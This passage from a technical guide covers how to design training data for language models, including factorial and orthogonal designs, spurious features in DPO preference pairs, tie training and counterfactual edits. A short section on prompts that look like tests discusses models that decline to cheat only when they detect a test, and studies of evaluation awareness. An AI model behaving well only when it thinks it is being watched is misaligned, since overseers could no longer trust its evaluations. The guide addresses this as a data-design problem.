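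A builder could instead draw the level of each factor at random, which works well for combinations of a few factors. With 10,000 examples, each pairing of levels from two factors would occur about 625 times. But the 4,096 full combinations would occur only 2.4 times each on average. About 360 would never occur, and about 1,700 would occur with only one of the two behaviours.

A fractional factorial uses a chosen part of the full design. Take tone, format and behaviour again, and code each level as +1 or −1. A half-fraction keeps the four cells in which the three codes multiply to +1:

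| Tone | Format | Right behaviour | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite (+1) | List (+1) | Accept (+1) | 250 |
| Polite (+1) | Prose (−1) | Reject (−1) | 250 |
| Blunt (−1) | List (+1) | Reject (−1) | 250 |
| Blunt (−1) | Prose (−1) | Accept (+1) | 250 |

Every pair of factors is balanced. Of the 500 polite prompts, 250 call for acceptance and 250 for rejection, and the same is true of the blunt prompts, the lists and the prose. Checking one nuisance variable at a time would therefore not reveal that the behaviour always equals tone times format. A model could learn to accept polite lists and blunt prose and reject everything else, which would give the right answer on all 1,000 examples without evaluating any of the claims.

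Statisticians call this aliasing. If T, F and B are the three columns of codes, then TFB = +1 in every row. Multiplying both sides by B gives B = TF, because B² is always 1. In the same way, T = FB and F = TB. *Generators and defining relationships*, a lesson on experimental design, lists the same aliases for any half-fraction of this kind. In a crop experiment with these aliases, the analyst could not separate the effect of B from the interaction of T and F. Analysts often accept this because interactions tend to be smaller than the effects of single factors. A dataset builder cannot make the same argument, because here B is the answer the model has to learn and TF predicts it perfectly.

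The balance of a design this size makes it efficient for finding software faults, but does not make it safe for training. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* gives an example with two operating systems, two makes of processor and two internet protocols. These make eight combinations, but four tests are enough to try every pair of settings. If Linux fails with one of the processors, one of the four tests will reveal it.

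A larger fraction of the same kind would not solve the problem. Box and Hunter (1961) set out the theory of these designs in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs* and graded them by resolution. For designs like these, resolution is the smallest number of factors whose product is the same in every run. The half-fraction above has resolution III. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) reports a resolution V design that used 16 of the 32 possible combinations of five changes to the training of small language models. Each change is aliased only with the product of the other four, so the study could separate the effects of single changes and of pairs. But if one of the five factors were the right behaviour in a dataset, the product of the other four would still predict it every time.

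The safe way to reduce a training set is to drop combinations of nuisance variables and keep both behaviours for each combination that remains. Suppose the prompts also vary in language (English or French), which makes 16 cells with the behaviour. Let L be the language. The builder could keep the eight cells where TFLB = +1, or the eight where TFL = +1:

| | TFLB = +1 | TFL = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells kept | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
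| Resolution | IV | III |
| Kinds of prompt that occur | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Accuracy of the best rule that ignores the claim | 100% | 50% |

The second design is better for training data because each kind of prompt it includes occurs equally often with each behaviour, although an experimenter would normally prefer the first for its higher resolution. However, the second design omits half of the kinds of prompt, and the model might behave differently on those.

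A builder who already has the first design can repair it by adding the missing half. This restores the full factorial, as NIST, the US standards agency, explains in its statistics handbook. If the number of examples is fixed, the builder can spread them over all 16 cells, provided somebody can write the prompts for each. Partly filling the missing half helps in proportion to its share of the examples. If it holds 10% of them, the product rule is still right 90% of the time.

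Resolution is still useful when the factors are features of whole datasets and the builder trains a model on each version. *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026) describes an improved agent-training dataset that differed from the old one in several ways, including how many steps each task took and how often it needed a repair. The comparison does not show which change mattered, and the paper recommends a factorial experiment with several training runs. A full design for six changes would need 64 datasets, but eight datasets could be enough to estimate the separate effect of each change if the interactions were small.

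### Orthogonal and covering arrays

Orthogonal arrays extend fractional designs to factors with more levels. An array has strength 2 if every combination of levels from any two factors occurs equally often, and strength 3 if the same is true of any three. The Latin square of teachers, subjects and formats is an orthogonal array of strength 2. *Combinatorial Testing* gives the example of an online shop with four settings, each with three options. These make 81 combinations, but nine tests cover every pair of options from different settings.

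For six factors with four levels each, 64 rows are enough for strength 3. Pairing each row with both behaviours gives 128 cells instead of 8,192, so no rule based on the six factors can predict the behaviour. The dataset would cover only 1.6% of the possible kinds of prompt, but it would include every combination of levels from any three factors. A builder could add small numbers of other kinds, always with both behaviours.

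A covering array requires only that, for every group of factors of a chosen size, each combination of settings occur at least once, as NIST (2019) explains in a tutorial on software testing. Covering arrays always exist, whereas an orthogonal array of the right shape may not, and they are never larger than the equivalent orthogonal array. NIST's example is a program with ten effects, each on or off, which makes 1,024 combinations. Thirteen tests are enough to cover every combination of settings for any three effects. According to JMP, a maker of statistical software, most failures in such systems come from interactions among a few components. Covering arrays also exist for systems in which some combinations are impossible.

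A single occurrence of a combination is enough to expose a fault in a program, but a model learns from the proportions in which combinations occur. If the behaviour were one more column in a covering array, some prompts could occur more often with one behaviour than with the other. Using every row equally often with both behaviours prevents this, and any remaining imbalance among the nuisance variables is harmless. Covering arrays also suit test sets, where the aim is to find combinations that make a model fail.

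Some planned cells may never be filled. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) planned a fractional design with 242 configurations of a system that looks up documents before answering. Only 167 ran, because of limits on access to a model and problems with a database, and one factor lost a level completely. The study could still estimate the effects of single factors and 28 interactions. A dataset builder who loses a cell should also remove the matching cell with the other behaviour, because the prompts left in that cell would predict the answer.

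### Brunswik's objection

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to orthogonal designs because they separate variables that go together in life. People judge the world by correlated clues, such as an object's distance and how large it looks. An experimenter who varies these clues independently creates situations that people rarely meet, so their behaviour in the laboratory may reveal little about their behaviour elsewhere. Brunswik preferred to sample situations from ordinary life. In a study he published in 1944, a student was interrupted at random moments over several weeks and asked to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at.

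The objection applies to crossed training data in two ways. Crossing can produce prompts that few people would write, such as a question about pension law in a small child's vocabulary. It can also teach a model to ignore useful clues. Suppose users agree with 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Then λ is ln 4 when the user agrees, so their agreement should multiply the odds that a claim is true by four. That would raise the model's estimate from 50% to 80%, but from 1% to only about 4%. Data that crossed opinion with truth would teach the model to ignore the user in both cases, which makes little difference when the model is already confident but discards good evidence when it is unsure.

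Wei and colleagues' filter reduces this drawback because it leaves mostly claims that the model can judge without help. The model may still apply the same lesson to claims it is uncertain about. A builder could add examples in which the model cannot determine the answer and responds that the user may be right, though Wei and colleagues did not test this.

Researchers who use conjoint experiments have an answer to the first part of the objection. Brandon de la Cuesta, Naoki Egami and Kosuke Imai pointed out in 2022 that drawing every level with equal probability averages the results over an unrealistic population. In a study of voters, for example, this would give rare kinds of politician as much weight as common ones. They proposed drawing profiles from a realistic distribution, or weighting results to match one. The attributes are then correlated as they are in life, but the researcher still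 assigns profiles to respondents at random.

A dataset builder can do much the same. Suppose that 40% of real prompts are polite prose, 40% are blunt lists, 10% are polite lists and 10% are blunt prose. A set of 1,000 examples could keep these proportions, with true claims in half of each group. Tone would then predict format 80% of the time, as it does among real users, but neither would predict whether to accept the claim. The rare kinds of prompt would get fewer examples than in an equal design, so the builder has to judge how many examples they need.

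Weighting does not answer the second part of the objection, because crossing removes the link between the clue and the behaviour. Whether to remove that link depends on whether the model should use the clue. For example, a builder should not cross a user's vocabulary with the depth of the explanation, because vocabulary is a useful clue to expertise. Crossing vocabulary with the truth of a claim is safer, because a true claim stays true however the user words it.

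### Crossed attributes in synthetic data

When a language model writes the training data, the builder can cross attributes by putting the chosen levels into each prompt. In *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (2023), Yu, Zhuang and colleagues applied this idea to text classification with a method called AttrPrompt. A simple prompt names only the class, such as the topic of a news article, while AttrPrompt adds randomly chosen values for attributes such as length and style. Yu and colleagues report that simple prompts produced data with marked biases, for instance towards certain regions, and that AttrPrompt matched the performance of simple prompts at 5% of the cost of querying ChatGPT. This comparison is evidence for varying the attributes, but it does not isolate the benefit of keeping them independent of the class.

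Some of AttrPrompt's attributes take different values in each class. This is reasonable for subtopics, since they help define the class and a list for sport would not work for politics. But style is a nuisance variable, so its values should come from one list, with the same probabilities for every class.

*Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method for pretraining, using synthetic documents that demonstrate particular grammatical constructions. The researchers drew each document's genre at random, along with words from a list of 10,000 common ones. If the same draw applies to every construction, a model cannot learn to associate a construction with a particular genre.

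*Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates data for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for purposes such as search. The pipeline prompts a language model to reject any attribute that has only one valid option for the task. For instance, depth of reasoning cannot vary in a task that always needs deep reasoning. A builder of post-training data should apply this check to each behaviour separately. For example, the severity of a possible harm cannot be crossed with the behaviour if it has four levels among prompts to refuse but only one, "none", among prompts to answer.

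### Prompts that look like tests

Whether a prompt looks like a test is another nuisance variable that a builder might want to cross. If every training example of a model declining to cheat has the tidy files and invented company names of a test, the model may learn to decline only in such settings. A crossed set would include the same opportunities to cheat in prompts that look like ordinary work. It would also include harmless tasks that look like tests, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse whenever a prompt looks like one.

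No published study appears to have trained a model on data that cross test-like appearance with the behaviour taught. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) deliberately confounds the two to create a model for studying awareness of tests. Its training data include benchmark examples only if the model's output contains a certain marker, and ordinary user conversations only if the output lacks it, so test-like appearance perfectly predicts the marker.

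The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) crossed part of this design to measure awareness, without training on the results. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the institute took summaries of tasks from its staff's use of the coding assistant Claude Code and ran them in its test environment. This separates the task from its surroundings, because the same kind of task occurs in both real and test settings. The high-stakes tasks in its tests are harder to match, since models probably do not yet do such work in real use. A builder could make the surroundings look ordinary, but a capable model might still recognise the task itself as a test.

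## Balance in preference pairs

In SFT data, a builder balances a nuisance variable against the behaviour in each example. In preference data, DPO learns from the differences between the two responses in a pair. It learns nothing about length from two long responses, but it might from a long response paired with a short one. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) works out which differences make DPO rely on a spurious feature, and proposes adding pairs of equally good responses to the data as a remedy.

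### How DPO comes to rely on a spurious feature

The analysis describes each response by a list of numbers, some for core features such as accuracy and some for spurious ones such as length. Let d be the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. Moya and colleagues assume that DPO's implied reward is a weighted sum of the features. The difference in reward between the two responses, or margin, is then

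z = β w·d,

where β is the constant in DPO and w is the change that training has made to the weights. The loss on the pair is −ln σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each pair pulls the weights in the direction of d with strength β(1 − σ(z)), so the pairs that the model gets wrong pull hardest.

For small margins, σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4. The average pull over the whole dataset is then

(β/2)μ − (β²/4)Σw.

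Here μ = E[d] is the mean difference, and the second-moment matrix Σ = E[ddᵀ] contains the average product of every two feature differences. Training settles where the pull is zero, which gives

Σw = (2/β)μ.

Let the subscripts c and s mark the core and spurious parts. Solving for the spurious weights gives

w_s = (2/β) K⁻¹ (μ_s − Σ_sc Σ_cc⁻¹ μ_c), with K = Σ_ss − Σ_sc Σ_cc⁻¹ Σ_cs.

The spurious weights are zero only if the bracket is zero, and either of its two terms can give a spurious feature weight. Mean bias (μ_s ≠ 0) occurs when chosen responses have more of the feature on average than rejected ones. It acts from the first training step, when w is zero and the pull on the spurious weights is (β/2)μ_s. Leakage (Σ_sc ≠ 0) occurs when differences in the spurious feature correlate with differences in quality. Its effect builds up as the core weights grow, because the spurious weights adjust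 to them.

The derivation assumes that changing a spurious feature leaves the preference unchanged if the core features stay fixed, as in the invariance test. It also assumes that training changes only the weights of the features, that the margins are small, and that no feature difference is an exact combination of the others. A real language model can change its features during training, so for such models the result suggests what may go wrong but does not predict exact weights.

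### An example with two features

Suppose that quality is the only core feature and length the only spurious one, and scale both so that the mean square of each difference is 1. If ρ is the average product of the two differences, the spurious weight is

w_s = (2/β)(μ_s − ρμ_c)/(1 − ρ²).

With μ_c = 0.8, μ_s = 0.4 and ρ = 0.3, the fraction is 0.16/0.91, or about 0.18, and the weight on quality is about 0.75, both in units of 2/β.

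A dataset of 600 pairs can have exactly these averages. The quality gap is large (1.4) in half of the pairs and small (0.2) in the other half. The length difference is +1 if the chosen response is longer and −1 if it is shorter. The table compares this dataset with three rearrangements of it.

| Dataset | Chosen response longer, large gap | Chosen response longer, small gap | μ_s | ρ | Weight on length | Weight on quality |
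|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 205 of 300 | 215 of 300 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Mean bias removed | 225 of 300 | 75 of 300 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.26 | 0.88 |
| Leakage removed | 130 of 300 | 290 of 300 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Both removed | 150 of 300 | 150 of 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

The second row is counterbalanced, since the chosen response is longer in exactly half of the pairs. Yet the model learns to prefer shorter responses, and more strongly than it preferred longer ones before. This happens because training soon fits the pairs with a large quality gap, where the chosen response still tends to be longer, and those pairs then have less influence. Most of the remaining influence comes from pairs with a small gap, where the chosen response is usually shorter.

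The last row crosses length with the size of the quality gap, so the longer response is the chosen one in half the pairs at each gap size. This removes both terms. Doing the same with real data requires knowing how much better each chosen response is, which an ordinary preference label does not record. A builder could use scores from a judge model to sort the pairs into rough bands by gap size.

Counterbalancing does not always overcorrect. The chosen response is longer in 420 of the original 600 pairs. If the builder discarded 240 of those 420 at random, the weight on length would fall to about 0.02. Random removal works here because length has little relation to the size of the gap in the original data (205 against 215). ρ is 0.3 only because chosen responses tend to be both better and longer.

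The margins in the example reach about 2.4, where the straight-line approximation is rough. The signs of the weights are therefore more reliable than their exact sizes.

### When the two terms cancel

The spurious weight is also zero when the mean length difference, μ_s, equals ρμ_c, the difference that the quality gaps alone would predict (0.24 in the example). The model therefore learns to favour length only if chosen responses are longer than their quality accounts for.

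Moya and colleagues state that mean bias or leakage "generically" produces a nonzero spurious weight, which allows for exact cancellation as a rare exception. But the exception includes a standard model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing one response over another equal the difference between their scores. If those scores are weighted sums of the core features alone, and the model being trained can observe these features exactly, then DPO with unlimited data recovers the right weights and gives length no weight, however closely length correlates with quality.

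Real training can easily fail to meet the conditions for this exception. A model's estimate of quality may be rough, in which case length adds information about which response is better. Labellers may not follow the Bradley–Terry rule. Training may stop before the weights settle. In one of the paper's simulations, where the labels did follow the rule, the spurious weight overshot early in training and then drifted down. A developer who makes a single pass through the data could end up with a weight that is still too high.

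If the terms do not cancel, adding more pairs from the same source does not change μ or Σ, so the weight stays the same. Moya and colleagues split the model's shortfall after deployment into an estimation error, which shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs, and an error from the change in the data, which does not shrink as pairs are added. The second error depends on the spurious weight and on how far the mean difference μ_s moves. In the original dataset above, μ_s is 0.4 and the average margin is 1.34. If μ_s stayed at 0.4 after deployment, the weight on length would do no visible harm. If μ_s moved to −0.4, so that length favoured the worse response, the same weights would give an average margin of 1.05.

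### Why random labels help on ties

A builder usually cannot choose the preferred response at random, but can when two responses are equally good, because neither label is wrong. In tie training, the builder collects pairs of responses that match in quality but differ in spurious features, randomly marks one response in each pair as chosen, and adds these pairs to the ordinary preference data. The DPO loss stays the same.

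Suppose two responses are equally good, a coin flip decides which is labelled as preferred, and the model favours the longer one by a margin of 2. If the coin picks the longer response, training raises the weight on length with a strength of 1 − σ(2) = 0.12 (leaving out the factor β). If it picks the shorter one, training lowers that weight with a strength of 0.88. The average effect is therefore to lower the weight on length with a strength of 0.38. As the margin shrinks to zero, both strengths approach 0.5 and the average effect disappears. The weight on quality does not change, because the two responses do not differ in quality.

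The coin flips make the mean difference across ties zero, so ties add nothing to the numerator of the two-feature formula. They add only to the spurious part of Σ. With t ties for every ordinary pair, and a mean squared length difference of v within ties, the weight on length is

w_s = (2/β)(μ_s − ρμ_c)/(1 − ρ² + tv).

If ties make up 30% of the data, t is 3/7. In the example, ties with a length difference of 1 reduce the weight on length from 0.18 to 0.12, and ties with a difference of 2 reduce it to 0.06. The weight on quality rises slightly towards 0.80. Ties cannot change the sign of the weight on length, because they leave the numerator unchanged. They would also reduce the overcorrection in the counterbalanced dataset, from −0.26 to −0.09 with a length difference of 2.

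A dataset made up only of ties would remove the spurious weight but would teach the model nothing about quality. When there are several spurious features, the proof needs a further condition to rule out ties that reduce the model's reliance on some of them but increase its reliance on them overall. In simulations with five core and five spurious features, the spurious weights shrank by about the predicted amount. With 30% ties, and five times as much spurious variance in ties as in ordinary pairs, the weights were predicted to fall to about a third of their original size.

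When ties are labelled at random, a small set can end up with more of one label than the other. Including every tie twice, once with each label, removes this imbalance but doubles the number of tied pairs.

### Tests on hotels and a small network

Moya and colleagues tested ties on Llama 3.2 1B with a synthetic task in which the model chooses the better of two hotels for a user. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, including street number, building age and lobby size, did not affect the answer but correlated almost perfectly with quality in the training data. They trained one model on 5,000 ordinary pairs and others on the same pairs plus enough ties to make up 30% of the data.

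Each tie compared two hotels of nearly equal quality. In informative ties, one hotel, chosen at random, had the best values for all seven irrelevant details and the other had the worst. In uninformative ties, the details followed quality as usual, so they differed little between the two hotels. The tests kept, removed or reversed the link between the details and quality.

| Training data | Link kept | Link removed | Link reversed |
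|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Both tie conditions used the same amount of data, so the difference between them on the reversed test must come from the kind of tie. Even uninformative ties gave more than half of the improvement. When only a tenth of the ties were informative, accuracy on the reversed test was 81.7%.

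A model that ignored the irrelevant details would do about equally well on all three tests. The model trained with informative ties did not, and it did worst when the link between quality and those details was removed. This may be because two hotels of similar quality can then differ greatly in the details, whereas they still have similar details when the link is reversed.

The model also had a position bias that ties did not remove. With informative ties, accuracy on the reversed test was 80.6% when the first hotel was the right answer and 92.9% when the second was.

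In a separate set of runs, Moya and colleagues varied the share of ties from 0 to 50%, with five runs at each setting. Accuracy on the reversed test rose from 64.1% to 86.4%, and just over half of that gain (11.4 of 22.3 percentage points) came from raising the share from 0 to 10%. The results also varied less from run to run as the share of ties grew.

The other experiment trained a small neural network from scratch as a reward model. Its inputs were the core and spurious features scrambled together by a fixed random function, so no single input was purely spurious. Without ties, its accuracy on reversed pairs stayed at about 25%, well below chance, as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up 25% of the data, accuracy on them reached about 70%, and accuracy on pairs like those in training did not fall. Ties made little difference in small training sets, where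 estimation error was still large.

The 25% result is a severe case. One of the spurious features carried much less noise than the core features (0.15 against 1.0), so it predicted quality in training better than they did. A learner could therefore fit the training data better by using it, and more data of the same kind could only reinforce this.

Neither experiment compared ties with an equal number of counterbalanced pairs. In the hotel task, for example, the researchers could have added ordinary pairs in which the better hotel had the worse details half the time. The results show that ties help, but not whether they help more than counterbalancing, which is simpler.

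### Whether ties only change the data

Tie training weakens the correlation by changing the data, as counterbalancing and crossing do, but it requires the builder to know less. To cross length with the quality gap, the builder has to measure both, whereas using a tie only requires knowing that two responses are equally good. The random label then balances every feature in which they differ, including features that nobody has listed, much as shuffling system prompts does.

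This advantage is so far theoretical, because the researchers knew the spurious features in the experiments and built the ties to vary them. Natural ties also cannot reduce reliance on a feature that never differs within a pair. For example, they cannot reduce sycophancy if both responses always agree with the user.

Moya and colleagues suggest several ways to build ties. A developer who knows the spurious feature can edit it directly. A developer who has only a list of suspected features, such as style and formatting, can vary each one with edits that preserve the content. Without a list, the developer could combine responses from different prompts, as some augmentation methods do to make neutral pairs. If labellers can mark two responses as equally good, the developer could also keep those pairs instead of discarding them.

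All of these methods depend on someone judging correctly whether two responses are equal. Small errors in random directions matter little. In a simulation where tied responses differed slightly in their core features (a variance of 0.1, compared with 5 for the spurious features), ties still reduced the weights on spurious features about as much as predicted.

A biased judge is a more serious problem. Suppose a judge scores each response as its quality plus 0.1 times its length. The judge will call two responses equal when one is 0.1 lower in quality for each unit it is longer. Random labels on these pairs push the model's margin towards zero, and the margin is zero only when w_s = 0.1w_c. Enough such ties would give the model the same bias as the judge. In the two-feature example, w_s starts at about 0.24w_c, so the ties would still more than halve the relative weight on length. But if w_s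 had started below 0.1w_c, the ties would increase that relative weight.

The same limit applies to the difference between a response that looks good and one that is good. Suppose quick labellers like confident code, while a slower expert runs the code and reads it closely. Ties the expert has confirmed can reduce the model's reliance on features that impress only the quick labellers, but not on features that also fool the expert.

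A judge that finds two responses nearly equal could perhaps look harder and say which is slightly better. A correct label would add some information about quality, but less as the gap shrinks. Looking harder also takes more work, and a small bias has the most influence on close decisions. If the judge slightly favours length, the longer response will win most of the close cases, and training on those labels will strengthen the bias. Assigning the label by coin flip avoids this problem, although the judge's bias can still affect which pairs count as equal.

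### Ties compared with pairs aimed at one feature

A builder who knows which feature is causing a problem can add pairs in which the better response has less of that feature. To counter a preference for length, for example, the builder can add pairs in which a short, correct answer is preferred to a long, worse one. Counterbalancing often means adding pairs of this kind.

Each aimed pair has a stronger effect than a tie. If length gives the longer response an advantage of 2 in the margin, and we ignore the contribution of quality, an aimed pair pushes the model away from favouring length with a strength of 0.88, compared with an average of 0.38 for a tie. If the advantage is only 0.2, the figures are 0.55 and 0.05. Aimed pairs also teach the model something about quality, but ties do not.

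However, an aimed pair still pulls with a strength of 0.5 when length has no weight, so too many of them can make the model penalise length. The builder therefore has to decide how many to include, and the counterbalanced dataset in the earlier table shows that an equal number of wins for long and short responses is not always the right balance. Ties do not require this decision because their average pull is zero when length has no weight.

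Aimed pairs also work only for features that the builder can name and measure. A builder could therefore use them against a few known problems and add ties for the remaining differences. This combination seems sensible, but the experiments did not test it.

### Selecting the most useful ties

Training on a tie has no effect on average if the model already gives both responses the same reward, because the two possible labels change the model by equal amounts in opposite directions. *Selective Tie Learning*, a later paper by Moya and colleagues, used this fact to get the same benefit from fewer ties.

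Under their simplest rule, the developer first trains a model on the ordinary pairs alone, then uses it to calculate the margin on every tie in a pool. The developer adds the ties with the largest margins, in either direction, to the ordinary pairs and trains a new model on the combined set from the original starting point. The developer doesn't need to know the spurious features at the selection stage, because a true tie can have a large margin only if the model is relying on something irrelevant.

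A rule that takes more computation estimates each tie's influence on the model's overall reliance on spurious features. It considers both the margin and how the other weights will readjust. Some ties increase the reliance, because training on one tie can strengthen a different spurious feature. In a linear model, the rule correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 99.8% of ties. If the differences within ties follow a suitable normal distribution, the expected influence of a tie with margin m is proportional to m tanh(m/2). This grows with the size of m, which justifies the simpler rule.

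Moya and colleagues tested selection on a new version of the hotel task and on a task with emojis. In the emoji task, each pair had a safe response and an unsafe one, and the safe one was always preferred. The researchers inserted small blue diamonds into the text, usually more of them into the safe response. Each tie paired a safe response with the same response stripped of its diamonds. The table gives accuracy on the reversed tests after training on 5,000 ordinary pairs and some or all of a pool of 2,000 ties.

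| Task and model | 500 random ties | 500 ties with largest margins | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Llama 3.2 1B | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Emojis, Llama 3.2 1B | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| Hotels, Qwen3 4B | 27.2% | 62.6% | about 82% |
| Emojis, Qwen3 4B | 63.4% | 71.1% | about 80% |

Without ties, accuracy on the hotel task was 30.5% for Llama and 12.7% for Qwen. With Llama, 300 selected ties did better on hotels than 750 random ones, and 500 selected ties did better on emojis than 750 random ones. In a small neural network, 500 selected ties did better than 1,500 random ones. The selection rule that needs more computation did about as well as the simple one on hotels with Llama but worse on emojis. The Qwen results come from a single run and are less steady, with accuracy on hotels falling from 55.7% with 300 selected ties to 46.0% with 400.

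Selecting ties reduces the number used in training, but it does not always reduce computation. Using the whole pool adds 2,000 pairs to the original 5,000, while selection adds only 500 but first requires a complete training run on the ordinary pairs. Selection makes most sense when a model trained on the ordinary pairs already exists, as when a developer finds a fault after training and wants to correct it.

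But continuing to train the faulty model is a poor substitute for starting again. On the hotel task with 100 selected ties, continued training did better than a fresh start (67.3% against 55.9%), but with all 2,000 it did much worse (80.2% against 95.3%). Continued training also improved accuracy without making the model less sensitive to irrelevant details. Moya and colleagues measured the average squared margin between hotel profiles that differed only in those details. It was 27.4 before ties and 0.5 after a fresh start with the whole pool, but 32.8 after continued training.

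Ties can also reduce accuracy on data like the original training set, where the spurious features do help predict the answer. With Llama and the whole pool, accuracy on such data fell from 96.1% to 92.6% on emojis but hardly changed on hotels.

All of these ties were exact or nearly so, because the researchers changed a known feature and left the rest of the response alone. In a pool of natural ties, the judge will have called some pairs equal that differ in quality. A good model will often give such a pair a large margin because of that difference, so the simple rule will tend to select the judge's mistakes. Random labels on those pairs would weaken the model's preference for quality. A builder who selects natural ties by margin should therefore have someone recheck the selected pairs before training on them.

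## Rewriting examples to change one feature at a time

A counterfactual rewrite is a copy of an example, edited to change one chosen feature and as little else as possible. The right behaviour changes if the edit alters a core feature and stays the same if it alters a spurious one.

| Version | Prompt | Right behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Kindly elucidate how quicksort operates." | Explain in prose |
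| Core feature changed | "Kindly furnish a program that performs quicksort." | Write code |
| Spurious feature changed | "how does quicksort work" | Explain in prose |

Either kind of edit can balance the thousand confounded prompts, which had 450 in each large cell and 50 in each small one. If the builder adds a core edit of every prompt, the 450 formal requests for code produce 450 formal requests for prose, which join the 50 already in the dataset. The other cells grow in the same way, so each ends up with 500. Adding a spurious edit of every prompt gives the same totals. A builder who could only select from the existing prompts would have to cut the two large cells to 50 each.

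To make a spurious edit, the builder has to know which feature is causing trouble. A core edit requires knowing what determines the right behaviour and, in SFT, supplying a new response. But after a core edit, every unchanged feature occurs equally often with both behaviours, including features nobody has listed.

### Film reviews with the verdict reversed

For *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to reverse the verdicts of about 2,400 film reviews. The workers were told to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and three stars to eight. Other workers edited pairs of sentences so that the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each review took about five minutes to revise, and each sentence about four. Workers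 received $0.65 per revision and $0.15 for each check of a sentence pair, and the study cost $10,778 in total.

The table gives accuracy on reviews for a small network trained from scratch (a Bi-LSTM) and for BERT, an early pretrained language model.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM: originals | Bi-LSTM: revisions | BERT: originals | BERT: revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
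| 1,700 revisions | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400 originals | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 of each | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The last two rows use the same amount of data. Replacing half of the originals with revisions greatly improved accuracy on revised reviews but lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary ones by 1.7 percentage points. A simpler classifier had used words such as "horror" and "romantic" to predict the verdict. The workers had no reason to change these words, so in the combined data they no longer predicted the verdict.

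The same workers revised the training and test reviews, so part of the gain may come from the model learning their habits. Text from other sources is a better test, and there BERT trained on the combined set scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews and 82.9% on tweets, compared with 80.0% and 79.3% after training on the same number of original reviews. These gains are smaller, but they cannot be explained by the workers' habits.

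### Edits that miss part of what matters

When two workers edited the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only about a quarter. There are evidently many ways to reverse a review's verdict, and each editor uses only some of them. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) uses a linear model to show how this can do harm.

Suppose a review has three numerical features: its opinion of the acting, its opinion of the plot, and the film's genre. In positive reviews they average 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and in negative reviews −0.6, −0.8 and −1, each with independent random variation of variance 1. Genre is spurious, but it predicts the verdict better than either opinion does. A least-squares fit with unlimited data gives each feature a weight equal to its average divided by

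1 + (the sum of the squared averages of all features that still predict the verdict).

In the original data, the divisor is 1 + 0.36 + 0.64 + 1 = 3. If we add an edited copy of every review, with both opinions reversed and the genre unchanged, each genre occurs equally often with each verdict, so genre gets no weight and the divisor falls to 2. But if we reverse only the opinion of the acting, each opinion of the plot also occurs equally often with each verdict. The data then don't distinguish the plot from the genre, and the model gives weight to neither.

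| Features edited | Weight on acting | Weight on plot | Weight on genre | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Acting and plot | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Acting only | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Plot only | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.11 |

The error is the average squared difference between a model's predictions and those of the model in the second row, measured on new reviews whose genre is unrelated to the verdict. Editing only the acting gives a higher error than not editing, even though the model no longer uses the genre.

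In general, let a be the sum of the squared averages of the edited core features, where the sum for all core features is 1. The error is then (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)), compared with 1/6 without edits, so partial editing increases the error when a is below 1/2. Joshi and He put this threshold at about 0.77, but they leave out the correlation between the edited and unedited core features in their derivation.

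They also found the effect in real edits. They sorted Kaushik and colleagues' sentence edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type. The comparison model trained on 1,400 unedited pairs. The columns give accuracy on three types of edit.

| Training data | Words substituted | Words inserted | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
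| Substitutions | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Each model did best on the type of edit it had trained on and usually did worse than the comparison model on the others. (The negation test has only 80 examples, so those figures are rough.) However, training on replaced phrases, a broader category, did little harm on other types of edit, and in a second task with yes/no questions, training on substitutions helped with every other type.

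Two changes reduced the problem. Accuracy on a different dataset rose when Joshi and He spread the same number of examples over more types of edit. A model trained on insertions also did about as well as the comparison model on substitutions and negation when edits made up only 10% of 7,000 training examples. A builder should therefore ask for several kinds of edit and add them to ordinary data rather than replace most of that data with them.

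Editors can also strengthen an existing confound. Even before editing, sentences that contradicted their partner contained "not" unusually often, and workers who needed a contradiction often created it by adding "not". After training on the edited data, accuracy on pairs that contained a negation but no contradiction fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. The sycophancy data of Wei and colleagues had the same fault, since every false claim used "is not".

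### Core edits for reward models

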